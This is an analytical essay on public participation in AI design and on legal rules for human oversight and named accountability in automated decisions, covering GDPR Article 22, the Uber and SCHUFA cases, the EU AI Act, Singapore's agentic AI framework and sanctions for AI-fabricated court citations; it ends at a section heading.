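Organisations can gain from the appearance of participation without giving anything up. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, the last meaning long-term partnerships that benefit both sides. Much existing participation in AI is work. People improve AI systems by labelling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, often without pay or knowing consent. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask these people for consent, offer them alternatives and pay them.

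Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the danger of using participation to claim legitimacy back to the British Empire, which did this in the 1920s when it ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs. They also worry that in sincere projects, volunteers may build a public collection of texts in their own language that mainly benefits companies with the computing power to exploit it. Authority within a project is therefore not enough if people lose control of what they made once the project ends.

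To measure how far research projects share power, Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 papers that described participatory design of AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, but only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. Project leaders chose most participants in 74 projects, and only 18 projects met the same people more than once.

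The sample partly explains the absence of vetoes, since a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have become a paper about designing it. The other figures are harder to attribute to the sample. These researchers wanted to involve people, so ordinary commercial deployments seem unlikely to do better.

One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, and argued that this was better than nothing. That is true if the two hours change something. But if the welfare office cites its June meeting as evidence of support, claimants may end up worse off, because the office can tell the next person who complains that claimants have already had their say.

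### Models built for everyone

A panel is possible when someone can identify the people affected. The provider of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks, can't do this because it doesn't know what all those tasks will be. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that this limits how much communities can shape such a model, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling". Corporate control reduces communities' influence further, since companies have little incentive to share decisions with outsiders.

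The AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for a model. It kept the principles with wide support and dropped the more controversial ones. Participants had no say in what the model would be used for or whether the company should release it. A teacher can vote on whether a model should be respectful, but Suresh and colleagues point out that she has more to contribute on the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom.

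They propose moving most participation to two layers above the foundation. In a "subfloor" layer, organisations in one field build shared data, tests and rules. For example, patient groups might pool recordings of different accents so that software for transcribing medical appointments works for more people. In the "surface" layer, each clinic decides with its own patients whether to use the software. Benefits agencies and claimants' groups could likewise maintain a shared set of cases with irregular incomes, and each welfare office could then consider with local claimants whether to use the software.

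This division of labour is sensible, though the examples are hypothetical and an adapted model still inherits flaws from its foundation model. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), which applies the Scandinavian tradition to AI, also concentrates on systems built on foundation models, because training the largest foundation models can cost more than a billion dollars.

The layers are less useful to people whose connection to a model is indirect, such as those whose online posts helped to train it. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people in such roles, including data workers and activists. They propose a shorter ladder, on which people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can meaningfully shape the outcome. Even informing people is extremely difficult at the scale of these models.

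### A ledger of what input changed

The duty to show what changed is perhaps the easiest of the four tests to neglect, because it arises after the participants have left. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes enforcing it with a "Participation Ledger", a machine-readable record that links each contribution to a change in the system, and each change to a test that anyone with access can rerun. The ledger also records the terms of consent and payment.

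In Mushkani's worked example, residents use an image generator to plan a waterfront promenade and notice that the pictures lack continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator enters their complaint in the ledger. The developers change the system and link the change to a fixed set of prompts, and people score the resulting images against criteria the residents wrote. The system passes, but a later version fails the same test. The facilitator, acting as the community's steward, then issues a "capability voucher" that pauses image generation until the developers fix the fault. The residents whose test revealed the fault receive credits, which the organisation can convert into pay.

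The repeatable test is the best part of this design because a complaint can still be checked after an update and after the original participants have left. The voucher depends on the organisation's commitment to obey it, which a contract could require. Developers write the entries about changes, so they could leave out inconvenient contributions. The ledger makes such omissions easier to detect if someone outside has the access and time to look.

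Mushkani has not tried the ledger in a live public system. He checked that sample entries fit the format, and compared the public documents of four urban planning projects with the information the ledger requires. None fully documented how contributions led to changes, and three gave no terms of payment, though the projects may have done more than they wrote down. He also warns that organisations could fill in the fields without sharing power, and that the records could expose participants to surveillance, which would matter a great deal to a claimant who criticises the office that pays her.

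### The case against more participation

Participation has to be paid for again in each new setting. Sloane and colleagues note that this conflicts with the business model of AI companies, which expect to enter new markets without a proportional rise in costs. The benefits are also hard to prove. Birhane and colleagues list gradual ones, such as confidence and shared knowledge, that they say crude cost-benefit analysis misses. Their criticism is reasonable, but it gives a budget officer little help in justifying the expense. More practically, agencies can share the expense and spend most where the stakes are highest. Leaving people out also costs money, which claimants lose when their payments stop by mistake.

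Participation need not delay decisions about whether and how to deploy by much. The Philadelphia residents needed only a couple of weeks to change the terms of a programme that would run for years. But people can't vote on every output. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that volunteers had about a minute to allocate each resource, so participants trained models to decide for them. A panel can also set rules in advance and review the results later.

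The charge that participants are unrepresentative is harder to answer. In Model Cities, participants were more often upwardly mobile workers than unemployed or very poor people. Birhane and colleagues say that invitations typically miss people who are worst off, have low literacy or lack time. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects and found that the researchers usually recruited participants themselves, often from the system's users or the people who produced its data. They recommend building lasting relationships with community groups and documenting how participants were recruited. This should help, although a community group can overlook people too, as the graphic workers' union did.

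Elected bodies can also leave people unrepresented. Arnstein cites Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that got its first member of Congress in 1968, only after a lawsuit. An imperfect panel may still hear from people the existing system has missed, though it shouldn't claim to speak for all of them.

Even the members of a representative panel would disagree. Claimants may want fast payments while taxpayers want fewer overpayments, and a workshop won't resolve that conflict. Birhane and colleagues therefore hold that participation can't replace democratic government, especially where the state uses coercion. A legislature should decide how strictly to pursue overpayments, and the panel can decide whether this software is an acceptable way to do it. Scandinavian unions took another approach. Sweden's DEMOS project assumed that workers and employers had a basic conflict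 of interest, and proposed a procedure for negotiating over computers instead of seeking consensus.

Finally, participation takes time from people who may have little to spare. Some Model Cities residents attended three to five meetings a week, and most didn't know that they could claim back the cost of babysitters and transport. "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions," one woman said of the surveys in her neighbourhood, adding that the interviewer at least got $3 an hour. Organisations can hold fewer meetings, let people decline and pay those who come. They should also let participants hire their own experts instead of having to become experts themselves. The welfare office would also need to make sure its software didn't flag the panel's fees as undeclared income.

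## What laws, regulators and courts require

In the European Union, the claimant's rights depend partly on whether software alone decided to stop her payments. If it did, the office may have broken the law. If the official decided with the software's help, different and mostly newer duties apply. Either way, the office has few obligations to consult claimants before it starts using the software.

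### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit or refusing a loan has such an effect, but choosing which advertisement someone sees usually doesn't.

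The article is worded as a right but works as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may let software decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to health data and other sensitive information.

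Most disputes are about the word "solely". European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines count human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. They don't count someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance added that reviewers must overrule the software when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

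The official who signs 300 claims a day has the authority to reject a flag, and she may be well trained. But she has only 90 seconds for each claim and doesn't have the payslips, so she can't consider all the relevant data. The welfare office is therefore probably making automated decisions and needs a law that permits them, even if its letters say that a member of staff reviewed the claim.

Once the office gives the official enough time and information to pass the test, Article 22 no longer applies, and the claimant loses her right under it to contest the decision. She may still be able to appeal under benefits law, but a driver or a loan applicant may have no equivalent appeal.

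Courts have sometimes used other laws to limit what public bodies can automate. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes an Italian case about software that sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. In 2019 an administrative court in Lazio ruled that software could have only an "auxiliary and instrumental role" in such decisions. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that linked government data to flag people for possible welfare fraud. The court found that the legislation violated the right to private life because it revealed too little about how the system worked. The court did not decide whether Article 22 applied.

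### When a score becomes the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

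If that argument had succeeded, the applicant would have had no one to turn to for an explanation, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had decided nothing. The Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, warned of this gap in March 2023. As Biber recounts, he reasoned that a score counts as a decision if it tends to predetermine what the lender does, because the lender's step is then a formality.

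The Court agreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was fully automated, and it affected the applicant significantly because, according to the German court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA was therefore making automated decisions itself whenever a lender "draws strongly" on its scores, even though a human decision followed.

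The ruling places duties on the organisation that knows how the score works. If an outside company calculated fraud scores for a welfare office and officials nearly always followed them, that company could be making the decisions under Article 22. It would then need a legal basis for them and have to explain their logic to claimants.

The Court did not set a threshold for "draws strongly". A high approval rate is obvious evidence of strong reliance, even if the flags are nearly always right, because Article 22 is about who decides.

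### The Uber drivers

Drivers from several countries have sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after losing their accounts. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported an early win for drivers, in which a court gave Uber a week to restore their accounts. The ruling was weak authority because, according to TaxiPoint, it was a default judgment, made before Uber had presented a defence, and the company was applying to set it aside.

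Uber defended a case brought by four drivers whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, describes how software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud before two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

The lower court accepted this review as sufficient, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 4 April 2023, as Fountain Court Chambers notes. The appeal court held that Uber had broken Article 22 in three of the four cases. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or heard their side. The messages closing the accounts didn't mention any specific conduct. The court concluded that the review by Uber's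 risk team in Kraków was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber won against the fourth driver because it had interviewed the driver before closing the account. The court thought this made real human intervention plausible. An interview is fairly weak evidence of that, since it shows that someone listened but not that the interviewer could have changed the result.

Other deployers may learn most from what Uber had to prove. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the employees made a difference, but it did not establish that they had ignored the files. A welfare office in the same position would need records of what its officials looked at, whom they contacted and how often they overruled the software.

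The court also ordered Uber to explain the automated part of the decisions, and ruled that trade secrecy did not justify refusing entirely. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, the union that backed the drivers, Uber had given more detail about its human review but nothing meaningful about the software. The penalty was growing by €4,000 a day.

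In a separate case, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines from the same case: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU.

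In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority considered the effect significant because drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were blocked. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

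The authority's finding was simpler than the appeal court's. The court had to decide whether two employees' review was real, while the authority found, in the CNIL's words, a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore confirms that even a temporary suspension can fall under Article 22, but it gives little guidance on how much review is enough.

Uber denies much of this and has appealed. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The regulator maintains that it sometimes did, so the appeal may have to settle a question of fact. Uber reportedly said that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, which doesn't answer the charge that software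 alone imposed them.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion, so the fine was a little under half the maximum. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations. As of October 2026, no court had issued a final decision.

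The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek their data, told Sterling that it was preparing a class action for compensation. Another collective claim, recorded in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, alleges that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. If a court agreed, Article 22 would cover decisions that software makes many times a day, and having a person review each one first would hardly be practical.

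The law may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. PPC Land observed in August 2026 that the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text.

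### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers many decisions that people make with help from software. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, screen job applicants or score people's credit. The welfare office's software would almost certainly be high-risk.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable a reviewer to:

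- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a recommendation despite evidence against it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

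Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers can do what the article describes. The provider can't ensure that the welfare office uses the oversight features it supplies, so Article 26 gives the office, as deployer, its own duties.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
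| Instructions | Write clear instructions, including the system's limits and oversight measures | Use the system according to them |
| Data | Meet quality standards for the data used to develop it | Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Problems in use | Monitor performance after sale and correct faults | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if it presents a risk |
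| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| People affected | Supply the information that deployers need | Tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them |

Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, and every deployer must cooperate with regulators.

Article 26 requires more than keeping a human in the loop, because the reviewer must also have authority and training. It doesn't mention time, however. A regulator could reasonably treat a workable caseload as part of the "necessary support", but the office could reply that the Act leaves it free to organise its own staff. Whether a hurried official satisfies Article 26 would then depend on how courts interpret "necessary support".

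Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they could face, how human oversight will work, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the regulator of the results. This could lead a deployer to record its caseload before it starts using the system, although the article doesn't explicitly require that.

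The Act also fills part of the gap in Article 22. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human makes the decision, so the claimant could ask how far the software influenced the official.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were originally due to apply to the listed high-risk uses, such as benefits and hiring, from August 2026. Amendments in 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts. Until then, the Act's standard for human oversight remains untested in court.

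### Britain, California and the US government

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's copy of Article 22 with rules that allow software to make most significant decisions alone, provided the organisation offers safeguards. The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. California has adopted regulations on automated decisions by businesses, which must comply from January 2027. US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025.

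| Rule | Whom it binds | What human involvement must include | What affected people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act | Public and private organisations | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by how far profiling produced the decision | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| California regulations | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | A reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Notice in advance, an explanation on request and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
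| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Oversight and accountability suited to the use | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |

The British change moves human involvement from before the decision to after it. An office in Leeds could let software stop the fruit picker's payments, as long as it told her and gave her a way to reach someone who could reverse the decision. This works less well for a claimant who doesn't understand the letter or can't survive a few weeks without money. Ministers can also define meaningful human involvement by regulation, so the test may change without a new act of Parliament.

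California's definition is the clearest of the three because it puts competence, real review and authority into the rule itself, while European law relies on guidelines and judgments. But it has the same all-or-nothing effect as Article 22. If a business's reviewers meet the definition, the business falls outside the rules on automated decisions, and consumers get neither the notice nor the opt-out. The business is the first to judge whether its reviewers qualify, and it has an interest in finding that they do. The regulations also don't cover government agencies, so they wouldn't help a benefit claimant.

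Under M-25-21, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. This applies whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the memo's requirements by adding a reviewer. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them.

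The memorandum is weaker in other ways. It doesn't define suitable oversight, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. A claimant would also find it harder to enforce than a statute, because it is an instruction to agencies.

### Duties to inform and consult

Most of these laws give people more information than influence. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and Article 26 also gives claimants and job applicants a right to know that such a system is being used. Informing people is the third rung on Arnstein's ladder. The Act doesn't require employers to ask for anyone's opinion, though it leaves stronger national and EU labour laws in place.

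Consultation is optional under Article 27 of the EU AI Act. The article doesn't mention it, and the Act's preamble suggests only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations when they gather information for the fundamental rights impact assessment. A welfare office, for example, could complete its assessment without speaking to a claimant.

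The GDPR goes slightly further. Before an organisation begins high-risk processing of personal data, it must assess the risks to people's privacy and other rights. Under Article 35(9), it must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", without compromising commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. European guidelines expect an organisation to record its reasons if it doesn't consult, or if it decides against the views it receives, so that a regulator can question them. However, the organisation initially decides whether consultation is appropriate, and it doesn't have to publish the assessment.

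The British Act keeps the UK's version of Article 35(9). California allows businesses to involve consumers in their risk assessments but doesn't require it. M-25-21 directs agencies to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. The memorandum it replaced specifically directed agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones.

Workers have stronger rights than claimants, mostly because of labour law. A 2002 EU directive requires larger employers to inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change the organisation of work, which can include new software. German law gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, a say in introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. This amounts to partnership on Arnstein's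 ladder because the employer can't proceed alone.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies similar ideas to companies such as Uber. According to the preamble in the Council of the EU's text, platforms can increase surveillance, power imbalances and opaque decision-making. When assessing data protection risks, platforms must seek the views of the people who work through them and of their representatives. The GDPR requires such consultation only "where appropriate", a condition the directive omits. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing automated monitoring or decision-making systems or changing them substantially. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate.

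The directive also addresses the drivers' complaint by requiring that a human being make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This addresses a problem the AI Act leaves open, which is that an official who fears her manager may not use her formal authority. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

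The directive itself does not give workers a veto. It gives the right to be consulted over new systems only to platform workers with an employment relationship, which excludes self-employed drivers, but its rule that only a human may suspend an account protects both groups.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late August, IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described that work as still under way. If a country has missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on Article 22 and existing national law in the meantime.

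## Rules that name a responsible person

Most of these duties fall on organisations, so the fruit picker could win her case against the welfare office without learning who chose the software. Other rules name a person as responsible for an AI application, or for a single decision or document that AI helped to produce. The value of these rules depends on what the named person must know, what they can stop and what they stand to lose.

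### Australia's accountable officials

Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA) *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most Australian federal departments and agencies. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountability*, each agency must name an accountable official, who answers for carrying out the policy across the agency, and an accountable use-case owner for each AI application within the policy's scope. The owner assesses the application's impact, monitors the application and repeats the assessment when necessary. The agency records the owner's name and email address in a register, which it sends to the DTA every six months.

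Owners must know the government's AI ethics principles and its impact assessment tool. They should also have the skills to spot risks, or be able to get help from someone who has them. For high-risk applications, owners must be able to identify and manage risks.

The standard is weaker on powers and penalties. It says accountable officials should have enough authority and influence to drive the policy, but it doesn't explicitly give them or the owners the power to suspend an application. Officials must report new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, but the standard says this requirement isn't intended to stop an agency from going ahead. It sets no personal penalty, so only the ordinary disciplinary rules for public servants apply.

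The standard also recommends that agencies consider splitting an owner's accountability between business and technology staff. The Digital Transformation Agency does something similar, with a system owner and an executive sponsor who are together responsible for safe use. Sharing accountability brings in people who understand the software. But if one person blames the software and the other blames the way staff used it, the register doesn't show which of them should answer for the problem. The standard doesn't require agencies to publish the register, so it helps the government find the owner but may not help a claimant.

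### Senior managers in British finance

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, regulators must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager personally, provided it can prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

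There is no separate senior manager role for AI. The chief of operations is usually responsible for technology, while the heads of lending or insurance answer for what happens in their own businesses. David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told a parliamentary committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*.

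It is less clear how much these managers have to understand. HCR Law, a law firm, asked whether a general grasp of a tool is enough or whether a manager must also know its more complex features. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for guidance on individual accountability by the end of the year (Linklaters, 2026). The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026). According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to seek expertise where they need it. The response creates no new rules. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, since telling managers to take reasonable steps largely repeats the legal test.

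An older case better illustrates the test. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks alongside the FCA, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not made sure the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready.

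Many firms now depend on AI suppliers in the same way. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee AI systems they had built, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers, and most relied on the suppliers' assurances and contracts. The Abarca case suggests that a senior manager who accepts such assurances without testing them takes a personal risk.

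Senior managers usually have the rank and budget to withdraw a system, but they need to hear that something is wrong. The FCA found firms that had deployed AI before deciding how to govern it, and their staff had no clear way to report risks when they emerged. FD Capital also noted that no enforcement case had yet shown what a manager must do to oversee AI adequately.

The FCA's review of AI in retail finance left the Senior Managers and Certification Regime unchanged in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026), but Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill that would move much of the regime's detail from statute into regulators' rules.

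### Singapore's framework for AI agents

A manager can't approve every step an AI agent takes, so the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), spreads responsibility across an organisation. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 2026 and was updated in June. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

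Leaders decide what agents may do and which data they can access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, security teams protect them from attack, and users follow the rules and report faults. At PwC Singapore, for example, several agents draft sections of internal reports. A use-case owner is accountable for whether the use is appropriate and the human oversight adequate. The team that built the system manages its guardrails and any changes to the underlying model, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

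IMDA wants a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments, deleting data permanently or sending messages. The approver should know the field well enough to judge the action. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and when the stakes are high, an organisation can require approvers to give a written reason for each decision. If no approver is available, the agent should not proceed. IMDA also suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond.

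One of its rules ties responsibility to real authority. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves, so an official who can't write off a debt couldn't have an agent do it for her.

The framework is less strict about naming a person. It says each agent's identity should be linked to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Linking it to a department brings back the problem of many hands, and a supervising agent can't answer to anyone. A deployer that wants an accountable person would have to make sure every chain of links ends with one. The framework sets no penalties, so what that person could lose depends on their employer and on other laws.

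### Clinicians who sign insurance denials

Several US states require a clinician to make certain decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

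Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making these denials "wholly or partly".

California also has an older rule that an insurer's letter refusing a treatment must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call that person to dispute the refusal, which makes the rule much more useful to a patient than a name in an internal register.

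These laws let insurers automate approvals, and they reserve clinicians' time for decisions that could hurt patients. The welfare office could do the same by letting its software clear claims but never stop them.

The clinician can refuse to sign a denial but can't switch off the software, and isn't required to know how it works. California makes the insurer review the tool's performance and open the tool to inspection. Penalties under the Act also fall mainly on the insurer. Clinicians may risk their licences, but states differ on whether reviewing claims counts as practising medicine. None of the three laws sets a minimum time per file, so a physician with 300 denials to review in a day would be in no better position than the benefits official. Plaintiffs in the litigation over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how much nursing care patients need, allege that an insurer let software override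 doctors' judgement.

The state laws also leave out many patients. Most Americans with insurance through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules.

### Lawyers who sign court filings

Lawyers are the best natural test of whether naming a responsible person works, because they were personally responsible for court filings long before AI. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. They can check a citation in minutes and refuse to file the document, and they risk losing money, reputation or the right to practise.

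Fabricated citations have continued despite such rules. Chatbots sometimes invent court cases that look real, and in 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting some. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held nearly 500 cases by October 2025, most of them from that year, and has kept growing. Many involve people who represented themselves and had no law licence at risk.

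The usual penalty for an American lawyer is a fine of one thousand to several thousand dollars, an order to pay the other side's costs, or a referral to the professional regulator. Some judges have gone further. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them, reasoning that fines and embarrassment evidently hadn't stopped others.

The leading English judgment is *Ayinde*, from June 2025, in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases for a homeless man suing a London council. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately invented the cases. A judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the second, a claim for about £90 million, the lawyers cited 45 authorities, 18 of which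 did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI.

The High Court said that lawyers have a duty to check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. It listed sanctions from a public reprimand to contempt of court and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, partly because she was inexperienced and there were questions about who had trained and supervised her. It referred her and the solicitor in the other case to their regulators. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against fake citations, and warned that it would ask in future whether they had done so.

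The count could be rising even if personal responsibility works, because it also depends on how many filings involve AI and how many fabrications somebody notices. Suppose lawyers use AI in 10,000 filings one year and 50 contain fake cases. The next year they use it in 100,000 filings, and 200 contain fake cases. The number of filings with fake cases has quadrupled, but the rate has fallen from 0.5% to 0.2%. These figures are invented, since nobody has reliable ones for the number of AI-assisted filings. Opponents and judges have also learned to look for fabrications, which raises the count further.

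The trend shows that a clear duty, an easy check and a real penalty are not enough to stop lawyers from citing fabricated cases. That is discouraging for the welfare office, because a wrong benefit flag is much harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. The trend doesn't measure how many fabrications the threat of sanctions has prevented, because there is no comparison group of lawyers who don't answer for what they sign.

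### Contributors who submit AI-written code

Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, is an open-source project that publishes its code and accepts changes from outsiders. Contributors have long had to add a line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The project's guidance on AI assistants forbids AI agents from adding that line. The human who submits the code must review it, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

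The LLVM project, which maintains a widely used set of tools for building programs, requires contributors to read and review AI-written code before asking anyone else to look at it. They must also be able to answer questions about the code, which is a practical test of knowledge because an experienced reviewer can soon tell whether a contributor understands a change.

The penalties are mild. A project can reject the code or ban the contributor, who may be a stranger using a pseudonym. But the volunteers who maintain the project don't have to accept anything, so bad code stays out by default. Reviewing it still takes their time. The curl project, which maintains a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in early 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports, each of which its maintainers had to read before rejecting.

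### What a name adds

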